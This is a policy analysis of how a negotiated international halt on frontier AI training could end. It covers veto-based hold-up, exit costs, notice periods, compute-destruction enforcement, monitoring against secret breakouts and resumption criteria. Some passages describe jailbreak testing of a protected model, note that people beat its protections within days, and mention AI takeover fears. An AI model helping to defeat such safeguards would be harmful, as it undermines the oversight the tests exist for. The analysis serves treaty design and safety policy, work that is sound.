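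The truce has lasted because each government can still withhold something the other needs. A lagging state that has agreed to lift a halt no longer has that leverage, unless the agreement restores the halt when the leading state fails to deliver the promised technology. The leading state would be wary of such a clause, because the lagging state could claim a failed delivery whenever it wanted another halt.

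### Charging at every stage

Governments might prefer to resume in stages, as in Plan A, so they can stop if a more capable system turns out to be dangerous. If each stage needs a vote, the lagging state can use its veto again at each one.

Holding more votes does not by itself increase the total the leader gives up. Suppose training resumes in two stages, worth 5 and 15 points to the leader, and the laggard needs at least 2 and 6 points to agree to them. If they always settle halfway between the laggard's minimum and the stage's value to the leader, the leader gives up 3.5 points and then 10.5, a total of 14, the same as in a single vote on both stages.

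The laggard can demand more if the leader has to invest between the votes. Suppose the leader must spend 6 points on data centres before the second vote, and the data centres are useless unless the vote passes. The second stage is still worth 15 points after that expense. But once the leader has spent the 6 points, a failed vote would waste them, so at the vote it would give up as much as 21 points' worth of technology. Halfway between 6 and 21 is 13.5, and the total given up over both votes rises from 14 to 17. A laggard able to make take-it-or-leave-it demands could demand 5 and then 21, leaving the leader 6 points worse off than if it had never begun. A leader that foresaw this might refuse the first stage.

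The laggard also learns from each concession how eager the leader is. If the leader quickly gives up 4 points for a small increase, the next demand will be higher. The leader may therefore bargain hard over an early stage even when it could easily accept the demand, which causes further delay. A single deal covering all stages would avoid this, but it would also remove the chance to stop if new evidence of danger appeared.

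Several states with vetoes can together ask for more than the leader would pay, even if each would be happy to resume for nothing. Suppose that nobody knows the leader's limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 points, and that n states each name a price at the same time. A higher price brings a state more if the leader accepts, but makes acceptance less likely for everyone. The best price for each state, given that the others reason in the same way, is

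20 / (n + 1)

The total demand is then 20n / (n + 1), and the chance that the leader accepts it is 1 / (n + 1). One state would demand 10 points and get them half the time, two would demand a total of 13.3 and get it a third of the time, and nine would demand 18 and get it a tenth of the time. The states would do better to make a single joint demand and divide what they receive, as developing countries have often tried to do in international negotiations, but each would still be tempted to hold out for a larger share.

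### Precedents from ozone, influenza and the seabed

The clearest case of large states being paid for their consent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out. Hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator, and supplying them all with CFC models could have undone much of what the members achieved.

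In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs developing countries would face in phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. India had also wanted a guarantee that companies would hand over the technology for making substitutes, but it got a weaker promise that members would take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on favourable terms.

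The fund pays for individual projects, and donors refill it every three years, so neither side has to trust the other with the whole amount. The first payment was modest, but by the end of 2019 donors had contributed more than $4 billion. The United States feared from the start that the fund would set a precedent, and the London amendment states that the fund is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues.

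China and India were deciding whether to accept a restriction, and without a deal they would have remained free to produce CFCs. The Montreal Protocol is therefore better evidence of what a state behind in AI might demand for joining a halt than of what it would demand for agreeing to end one. CFC substitutes also gave their owners no military advantage, so they were easier to share than frontier AI would be.

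Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to World Health Organization (WHO) laboratories, although others needed them at once. Indonesia had some of the world's highest numbers of human deaths from the virus. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. An Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia sent only a few samples while governments negotiated new rules.

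In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that use the WHO's influenza network together contribute about $28 million a year, half of the network's estimated running costs at the time. Vaccine makers that receive samples must also choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO and reserving at least 10 per cent for it to buy at affordable prices. Indonesia won these terms for all developing countries and got no special share.

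This case is closer to a veto over ending a halt in one respect: Indonesia needed vaccines against its own strains, so withholding the samples endangered it too, yet it waited more than four years. But flu viruses keep changing, so the WHO always needs new samples, and a country can stop sending them if companies break their promises. A laggard loses this kind of leverage once it consents to end a halt, unless the agreement requires it to consent again.

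In negotiations over deep-sea mining, developing countries won a right to technology on paper and then lost it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an international mining company, the Enterprise, to mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The convention required private mining companies to make their technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if it could not obtain equivalent technology on the open market. Developing countries had enough votes to insist on this, but few of them had any mining technology of their own.

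The countries that had the technology did not join. President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign, citing compulsory technology transfer among his objections, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. By November 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later. Almost all came from developing countries, which would have had to run the seabed system without most of the richest states. In July 1994 governments adopted a new agreement under which the technology clause "shall not apply". The Enterprise would instead have to buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. No company had handed over technology under the clause, because commercial mining had not begun.

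Most of the industrial countries joined after developing countries gave up the clause. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but three decades later the Senate had still not approved it or the Convention. States behind in AI could likewise be entitled to technology without having the means to collect it. However, the seabed dispute involved no halt, and the industrial countries lost little by staying out because low metal prices had made seabed mining unattractive. A leader that badly wanted to resume training would have less time to wait for better terms.

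## When the leader would leave or break the halt

A leader whose rival refuses to end the halt can do more than wait or meet the rival's demands. It can withdraw lawfully by giving the required notice and meeting the agreement's other terms. It can violate the agreement, either by training openly or by training secretly while remaining a member. It can also persuade a group of willing states to resume training with it, without the objector. How much a laggard can demand for its consent depends on how bad the best of these options would be for the leader.

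### How exit changes the price of consent

In the worked example, the leader loses 20 points from another year of halt and the laggard gains 8. Suppose that if the leader left, it would lose 14 points and the laggard would lose 6, both compared with an agreed resumption. These numbers are also invented. The leader's loss might come from sanctions, lost suppliers and the danger of a race without inspections. The laggard would have to run the same race from behind.

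Since 14 is less than 20, the leader would rather leave than wait. A laggard that believes this expects blocking to lead to the leader's departure instead of another year of halt, so blocking brings it a loss of 6 points rather than a gain of 8. It would consent without payment, and would even pay up to 6 points to keep the agreement together. The leader would pay at most 14. The bargaining range, which was 8 to 20 points, becomes −6 to 14. If the two states met halfway, the leader's payment would fall from 14 points to 4.

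If enforcement raised the leader's exit cost to 25, the leader would rather wait a year than leave, and the old payment range of 8 to 20 points would return. The halfway payment jumps from 6.5 points at an exit cost of 19 to 14 points at an exit cost of 21. Sanctions can therefore restore the laggard's bargaining power by making leaving only slightly worse for the leader than waiting.

A laggard could still drive the leader out of the halt by blocking a deal for too long. If the leader expected the laggard to block for three years, it would expect to lose 60 points by waiting, so it would leave even if leaving lost it 25. The laggard's veto is most valuable while the leader still hopes for an early deal.

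*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower bargaining with other states that hold vetoes. The superpower's ability to act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, helps it reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto. These agreements usually fall short of what it wants most. Under some conditions, uncertainty about whether the superpower would act outside the Council can lead it to act alone even though every state would have preferred a deal.

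Suppose, in the worked example, that the leader would lose 14 points by leaving the halt, but the laggard thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it would lose 25. If the laggard can make one final demand, it can ask for 14 points and be sure of getting them, or ask for almost 20, which the leader will accept only if leaving would lose it 25. The higher demand is worth about 17 points on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 6), so the laggard makes it. The leader then leaves, and loses 14 points while the laggard loses 6, although both would have preferred a deal at 10. The laggard would make the lower demand only if it thought there was more than about a 23 per cent chance that the leader would lose just 14 by leaving.

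A leader therefore has reason to show that it could leave, for instance by keeping a large training site ready or passing a law that would license new training runs. But the same preparations would also help it break the halt in secret, and they might frighten the other members into preparing too.

### Why the exit cost can be too high or too low

Barriers to exit make a halt safer by keeping the leader from resuming training too soon. But they also strengthen hold-up, because a leader that cannot leave has to meet the other states' demands to get the halt ended.

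The leader loses 22 − s points by waiting one more year, where s is the safety the year adds. If it would lose 4 points by leaving the halt, it leaves whenever s is below 18. That is too soon when s is above 8, because the two states together would still gain from waiting. If the leader would lose 25 points by leaving, it never leaves over a single year's delay, even when s is zero, so the laggard can prolong the halt after it has stopped making anyone safer.

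An exit cost of 14 would work well because the leader would then leave only if s fell below 8, which is when ending the halt is in the two states' joint interest. The 14 is the difference between the leader's own threshold for resuming, 22, and the joint threshold, 8. This is similar to efficient breach in contract law, where damages should match the other side's loss so that a party breaks a contract only when it gains more than the other side loses.

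Negotiators could not calculate such a figure in practice, because it depends on what a month of lead is worth to each side and what each gives up by waiting, and these change as AI improves. The leader would also judge s itself when deciding whether to leave, and it has a motive to underestimate s. A negotiator who thought a premature restart might kill everyone would reasonably set the exit cost too high and accept some hold-up as a result.

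### Notice periods and conditions for leaving

Scher and colleagues set high barriers to withdrawal in their draft agreement. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, cooperate with the other members until they can certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems after it leaves. This includes either placing its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or making them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for conditions this strict.

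A leader that followed these terms would lose the means to train, and probably much of its capacity to run existing models. Lawful withdrawal would therefore not help it resume training, so its threat to withdraw would not worry the laggard, and the laggard's veto would keep nearly its full force. The leader could still threaten to violate the agreement, but the draft would then allow the other members to use sanctions, sabotage or military force against its AI projects.

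Finke recommends four months' notice and assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so a state that leaves would mainly damage its reputation. The notice is short because a state that never signed might obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and begin to build a data centre, and members would then need time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site is 12 months. Roughly a quarter of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods shorter than four months.

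A notice period itself affects hold-up because the halt continues until the period ends. If gains and losses build up evenly over the year, each month of notice means the leader loses another 1.7 points before it can leave, while the laggard gains 0.7. The table applies these monthly rates to the base numbers and omits every other condition for leaving. The six-month case comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft under which the departing state would also explain which events endangered its supreme interests.

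| Notice | Leader's total loss if it leaves | Laggard's payoff from blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −6 |
| Four months (Finke) | 20.7 | −3.3 |
| Six months (the 2023 draft) | 24 | −2 |
| Twelve months (Scher and colleagues) | 34 | +2 |

With more than nine months' notice, the laggard gains by blocking even if it is certain that the leader will give notice the same day, because the time it gains outweighs the harm from the leader's departure. With four months' notice, the laggard loses 3.3 points by blocking a leader that is determined to leave. But the leader would lose slightly more by leaving than by waiting a year, so its threat to leave is believable only if it expects a longer delay. If the leader expected to wait two years and lose 40 points, it would leave under any of these notice periods.

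The leader could reduce the effect by giving notice of withdrawal before the vote on resumption and cancelling it if the vote passed. North Korea did something similar when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for two nuclear power reactors and to supply fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme. When North Korea withdrew again in January 2003, it argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

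If no outside state were able to build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. The leader could hardly call a veto unforeseen if it had signed a treaty with a consensus rule. It would have to pay the vetoing states to agree, wait, or break the law.

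The closest precedent for a leader's lawful exit is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In the late 1990s the United States wanted to build a national missile defence, and the Clinton administration asked Russia to accept amendments permitting one, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never entered into force. By then the two countries had signed a new, looser treaty on nuclear arms.

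The United States faced few consequences for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia gained little by refusing to amend it. An AI leader that left a halt might face worse consequences. Russia had little to fear from the American withdrawal because it could still overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build, whereas a state that was behind in AI might believe that the leader was months away from an irreversible advantage.

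### Enforcement against the leader

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows any member to take "protective actions" as a last resort when there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A state that has withdrawn remains a legitimate target.

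These provisions would be easier to use against a small country than against the United States. The Executive Council decides by consensus whether a member has violated the agreement, so if an accused member kept its vote, the United States could block a finding against itself. It could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, because that too requires consensus. China would then have to act on its own intelligence, and bombing a data centre in Virginia could start a nuclear war. Leaving the halt might therefore have far milder consequences for the leader than the agreement's text implies.

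Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make exit harder without relying on cross-border force. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. All new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, so that the remaining members could disable a departing state's chips by withholding approval. Or important data centres could be located in third countries, which could confiscate them.

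Each of these would make the leader's threat to leave much less believable. Chips that need foreign approval could also give a laggard another opportunity for hold-up, since it could threaten to withhold approval while the leader was still obeying the halt. The leader would have the same power over the laggard's chips, which should discourage both, but a state that had fewer chips, or whose economy relied on them less, would lose less from a mutual shutdown.

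Under Plan A, if the deal breaks down, each side destroys the computing capacity that the other has built since the deal began, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. New American data centres would be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without killing people or starting a world war. Forethought calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

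Two of the three difficulties Forethought identifies are technical. First, it thinks a race could be over within days, so each side would have to detect a violation and destroy the violator's data centres very quickly. Second, the violator might copy its model weights and research to a safe place beforehand, or send troops to defend the sites.

Forethought worries most that a government would not carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destroying them would also leave China further behind, because chips in storage would survive and the United States has ten times as many of those. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would have to destroy American chip factories and robots as well, and lose its own in return. Forethought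 estimates that this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop a country from punishing a violation. Forethought thinks the arrangement depends on both governments remaining convinced, through changes of president and years of lobbying, that a fast race would carry an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. It suggests, as a possible remedy, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval after a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

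A doubtful threat could still strengthen hold-up. Suppose the leader would lose 60 points if the laggard destroyed its data centres, on top of the 14 points it would lose by leaving. If the leader thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the laggard would carry out the threat, it would expect to lose 20 points by leaving, the same as by waiting a year. At any higher chance, it would stay and bargain over a payment of up to 20 points. But a 10 per cent chance of losing 60 points would not deter a leader that expected to gain 100 from winning a race to superintelligence. The threat could therefore fail to prevent the race it was meant to prevent and still help a laggard extract payment from a leader that only wanted to resume cautiously.

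One consolation in Forethought's argument is that the threat to destroy the data centres would become less credible as alignment research succeeded, if governments would carry it out only while they were frightened of AI. Leaving would then become less risky for the leader around the time when the halt ought to end. This might not apply to chips that need the rival's regular approval, because a government needs much less resolve to withhold approval than to launch an air strike.

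### How long monitoring can prevent a secret breakout

A state unwilling either to wait or to leave openly might cheat instead. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members leave with three months' notice, and as Finke notes, none has ever done so. But the Soviet Union, which helped to negotiate it, ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Even if a halt is easy to leave lawfully, a state might break it secretly, because leaving openly would warn its rivals.

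Gan models the decision to cheat as a game between a leader and a laggard, each of which can comply with a halt or secretly advance. A state's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both advance, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Gan bases these payoffs on the assumptions that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do, and that control of the technology is worth four times as much as everything else a surviving state would have.

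Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, if inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other state restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make the expected payoff from cheating no higher than the 2.5 from complying. At that level of monitoring, a state that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

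Inspectors have to find a breakout before it gives the cheater a decisive advantage. If the laggard breaks out, they have only its catch-up time, which shrinks during a freeze. They then have to work faster to have the same chance of finding the breakout, which makes monitoring more expensive. In Gan's model, each state gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, so cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than that.

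| Month of the halt | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff from complying, after that cost | Advantage over a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 1.80 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The advantage disappears after 18.9 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but both states would rather race than pay for it.

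Better terms can make cooperation last longer. If the agreement also commits the laggard to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's illustration, the risk of catastrophe under the halt falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent, and cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8. Gan's game ends there because too little of the planned 36-month halt remains for a secret breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart.

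Other changes shorten the limit. If a state needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months. The same happens if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six. If monitoring costs twice as much, the states never cooperate.

In the main case, the time available to respond to a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months, even though the leader's computing capacity would also be growing. If that time also shrinks, and if progress equal to the first 12 months of a full-speed race would be decisive, the leader's temptation to break out sets the limit at 12.4 months. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of control after an open race instead of half, the laggard would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the limit would fall to 10.8 months.

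Gan also tries the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's example, in which an open race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the halt would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Forethought has a similar worry about destroying data centres, because the other side fears a punishment less when it would also do great harm to the state that carries it out.

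A laggard with a veto may try to prolong a halt beyond the conditions that sustain it. If two states expected to resume after 18 months and the laggard blocked resumption for another year, the halt would have to last 30 months. With Gan's numbers, that is too long in both the main case and the case with matched safety research, and possible only if monitoring became much cheaper. The laggard might be demanding concessions for ending an agreement that was about to fail anyway.

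The laggard's bargaining power would also shrink before the limit arrived. In month 18 each state is only 0.04 points better off under the agreement than in an open race, so a leader would lose almost nothing by leaving. A laggard that wanted payment for its consent to resume training would do better to demand it early, when both sides still valued the agreement. But the leader may not yet want to resume at that stage, and would then pay nothing.

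Gan's dates are far less certain than this logic, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The game also covers only one review date and leaves out vetoes, payments and repeated renewals. States that expected to deal with each other for decades might cooperate for longer. A limit on new chips would slow the fall in catch-up time. Plan A, whose second halt lasts five years, would need such a limit or much cheaper monitoring to pass Gan's test.

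### Resuming with willing states

How much the leader would lose by leaving the halt depends partly on which countries leave with it. If the United States resumed training alone, it might lose access to the Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and South Korean memory chips its developers rely on. If the governments that control these supplies also resumed, sanctions by the remaining members would do much less harm, and the decision would look less like one country's bid for dominance.

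In the worked example, if a group of allies reduced what the leader would lose by leaving from 25 points to 14, the halfway payment to the laggard would fall from 14 to 4. The leader could therefore offer the allies up to 10 points for their support and be no worse off. It would no longer face one state's veto, but it would need the consent of several others. The allies would know how much the leader could offer and might bargain hard too, especially the Netherlands.

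A group of states could not easily restart training lawfully. Under the Vienna Convention, some members of a treaty may change it among themselves only if the change leaves the other members' rights intact and does not defeat the treaty's purpose. If a halt exists to prevent dangerous AI anywhere, a restart by the leading developers would defeat that purpose. The group would have to withdraw together or argue that the purpose had been achieved.

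Seabed mining is a recent case of a powerful state bypassing a deadlocked international body. The International Seabed Authority, set up under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its 36-member Council can adopt rules for commercial mining only by consensus. In 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsored a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules, but the Authority missed the July 2023 deadline. By 2025 more than 35 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, and a few of them on the Council were enough to block the rules.

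The United States has still not joined the Convention. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that Nauru had sponsored, applied for a permit to mine the Pacific seabed. China's foreign ministry said the order violated international law, and the Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could exploit these minerals outside the Convention. In July 2025 the Council ended another session without agreeing on the rules. In January 2026 the American ocean agency let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single procedure, and The Metals Company promptly filed a new application covering a larger area.

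The blocked forum was only one reason for the American decision. The Trump administration wanted nickel, cobalt and other metals that did not depend on Chinese supply, and it might have issued licences even if the Authority had finished its rules. But the company switched to another legal route after years of waiting for the Authority, and it could do so because that route had existed for 45 years. An AI leader could prepare a similar route before signing a halt by keeping a domestic licensing law in reserve.

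The United States also had no treaty to leave, which made its decision much easier than a leader's exit from an AI halt would be. But seabed miners need ships, ports, refineries and buyers, many of them in countries that belong to the Convention and could refuse to deal with them. A leader that already had its chips at home would need far less cooperation from others to start a training run. The countries that wanted a moratorium on seabed mining could still block rules at the Authority, but they had no power over an American licence.

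## Resumption criteria and who certifies them

A leader would have less reason to leave a halt if it knew in advance what would end the halt. Resumption criteria are conditions in the agreement that the parties must meet before anyone may train above the limit again. They could weaken hold-up because the parties would check whether a stated condition held instead of voting on whether they wanted to resume. A laggard that objected would have to dispute a particular finding, and the others could see whether its objection was justified.

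In the worked example, a laggard that blocks resumption for a year gains 8 points and the leader loses 20. If an independent body had to give a final ruling on any objection within three months, and gains and losses built up evenly over the year, the laggard would gain only 2 points from objecting and the leader would lose 5. The leader could then get the laggard to drop the objection with a concession worth between 2 and 5 points, instead of between 8 and 20. If a rejected objection also did more than 2 points of damage to the laggard's trade or reputation, the laggard would be better off not raising baseless objections.

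The criteria must also specify whether someone has to prove danger to keep the halt in place or prove safety to lift it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes both views. Righetti, a researcher, wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil, who also wrote a 2023 draft treaty, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Uncertainty would end a halt under the first rule but prolong it under the second. A state that was behind and wanted to stall would therefore prefer to require proof of safety, but so would anyone who thought that a mistake might kill everyone.

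### What earlier treaties say about ending

Finke examined nine earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Instead, they mainly set out how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Some run for a fixed period, like the first START treaty, which was to last 15 years with an optional five-year extension.

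The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, came closest to the opposite of a consensus rule. Any one party could end it for all the others by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, though the treaty had to last about 14 years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

Negotiators would therefore have little to copy, probably in part because several of these treaties restrict things their members never intended to permit again, such as biological weapons. Most advocates of a training halt, by contrast, want it to end eventually.

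Finke assumes that a compute cap would rise in steps, and so looks for conditions for relaxing it as well as for ending it. A good condition should meet four standards:

- Accuracy: it captures whether the dangers have really been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy its wording without its purpose, or somebody works to keep the halt in place after it has become unnecessary.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all the parties trust.
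- Sovereignty: a state whose view of the dangers changes still has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked before.

Finke graded seven kinds of condition against these standards:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so ending needs everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
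| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers alignment research, defences against misuse, and plans for effects such as mass unemployment. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, and no condition is graded high for both accuracy and verifiability. This is a serious problem for criteria meant to prevent hold-up, because a delaying state can exploit whatever is hard to verify.

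These are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. Finke gives a halt without criteria a medium grade for accuracy, reasoning that all parties would agree to end it once the risk had fallen, but concedes that it might continue after that. In the worked example, the laggard would refuse to end the halt even if it no longer made anyone safer.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments come to fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A negotiator who worried more about hold-up than about a premature restart would rank verifiability higher.

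### Five years to agree on criteria

Since nobody can yet write an accurate test, Finke would have states sign the agreement first and write the resumption criteria later. The proposal follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to particular cuts. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. The parties could also see how the cap affected safety research before writing those conditions.

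The proposed agreement lasts five years. A new organisation, set up during that time, proposes conditions for resuming training that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. These conditions need the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree on them by the end of that period, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke does not say what happens if they agree on neither option, but an agreement that "should end after 5 years" would presumably lapse.

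This default removes most of what a laggard could gain by obstruction. If the laggard rejects every proposed condition, the halt ends unless the leader agrees to extend it. With the base numbers, the laggard could not offer the leader enough to get an extension. A laggard that wanted the halt to continue would have to help write criteria that the leader could accept.

The leader, by contrast, would be tempted to find fault with every draft, wait for the deadline and resume training with no criteria in force. In the worked example, it would sometimes want to do so even when another year of the halt would leave the two states jointly better off. A leader that did not go that far could still use the deadline to demand weak criteria. Finke also warns that developers who expected the halt to expire could spend its last months preparing to train, so the limits might have to cover preparation too.

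A state that wants time also gets five years without having to block anything. The leader's models would keep improving under a compute cap, so the state behind might not catch up, but it could gain much of what a longer halt would offer. Finke's deadline therefore protects better against an endless halt than against one that merely lasts too long.

Finke suggests that if unanimity proves too difficult, the agreement could name a smaller group of signatories whose consent would be enough. Most signatories would then have no veto. But the United States and China would each keep one if both were in the group, and a government left out might refuse to sign.

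### Criteria that one party wants to fail

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt they propose, besides a successful record in alignment research. These include an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Governments might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical stability.

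Each added condition for resuming training may be reasonable, but it also gives a delaying state something else to dispute. Suppose AI has become safe enough, and the certifier has an 80 per cent chance of confirming each condition in a given year. The halt would have an 80 per cent chance of ending that year if there were one condition, but only a 33 per cent chance if there were five independent ones. A state that is behind could therefore lengthen the halt considerably just by supporting the conditions other states propose.

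The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it would be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This wording suits a public appeal, but a treaty that used it would leave open who counts as a scientist, how many must agree and whose public has to approve. A government that controlled its universities and newspapers could keep its own experts and citizens unconvinced.

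Even honest experts might disagree for years. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese specialists today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, although views may converge as the dangers become more apparent. A council of experts could instead estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But nobody could check such an estimate before acting on it, so a biased one would be hard to detect. Governments might also reject the council's answer because they cared more about, say, unemployment than the council did.

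The parties could draw up a list of research problems and resume training once they were solved. Some research aims to extract the algorithm that an AI system has learned and then prove that it meets a safety requirement. A computer can check such a proof, so a state behind in AI would struggle to dispute a valid one. It could still argue that the requirement was the wrong one, since proving that a system never produces certain outputs does not show that it is safe in other ways.

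A delaying state would therefore do better to influence the list of conditions. Finke notes that many AI developers consider provably safe AI unattainable, so requiring it would appeal to a government that hoped nobody would meet the condition. A less demanding condition is that researchers can explain a model's outputs using a complete set of concepts that people understand. No one has yet turned this into a precise test, so a state that is behind could always call an explanation incomplete.

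Inspectors could require that skilled testers fail to get harmful help from a system, for instance with a biological weapon. In an Anthropic experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours between them attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people beat the protections completely within five days.

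The result of such a test depends heavily on how many people take part. If each tester independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent with 100 testers and more than 99 per cent with 500. A laggard with the right to nominate testers could make almost any system fail by nominating enough of them. Its intelligence service could also find a weakness early and keep it secret until the test.

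The agreement could set the number of testers, their hours and the pass mark in advance. But developers could then prepare for that test instead of for real attackers. Keeping the questions secret would help, provided both governments trusted whoever kept them. The test would also reveal little about whether a system might pursue dangerous aims of its own.

The parties could agree to resume training after a period without serious harm from existing models, which people would go on using during the halt. Finke warns that somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could provoke incidents on purpose. For example, a state could secretly stage a cyberattack with a model that anyone can download, and investigators might never prove who was responsible.

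A state that wanted to prolong the halt might not need to do anything if resumption depended on a period without AI incidents. The AI Risk Repository, a database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a rule that allowed no incidents would never be satisfied. A rule that counted only severe incidents would be more realistic, but it would reward companies for concealing them and lead to disputes over whether the AI system or its user was to blame. Finke's high grade for verifiability therefore seems too favourable. The more basic weakness, as Finke says, is that a good record with today's systems is poor evidence about much more capable ones.

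If the halt could end only once a global AI project existed, a state could prolong it by refusing to join. Finke points out that a state whose membership was required would have considerable influence over whether the agreement stayed in force. It would have an effective veto even if the voting rules didn't grant one. Some governments might also stay out without intending to prolong the halt, because the project could become powerful relative to any single member.

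The condition could instead be that members together hold, say, 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, about 72 per cent of that capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, so the project could meet this condition without China but not without the United States. China, as the laggard, would lose its veto, so it would be unlikely to accept the condition.

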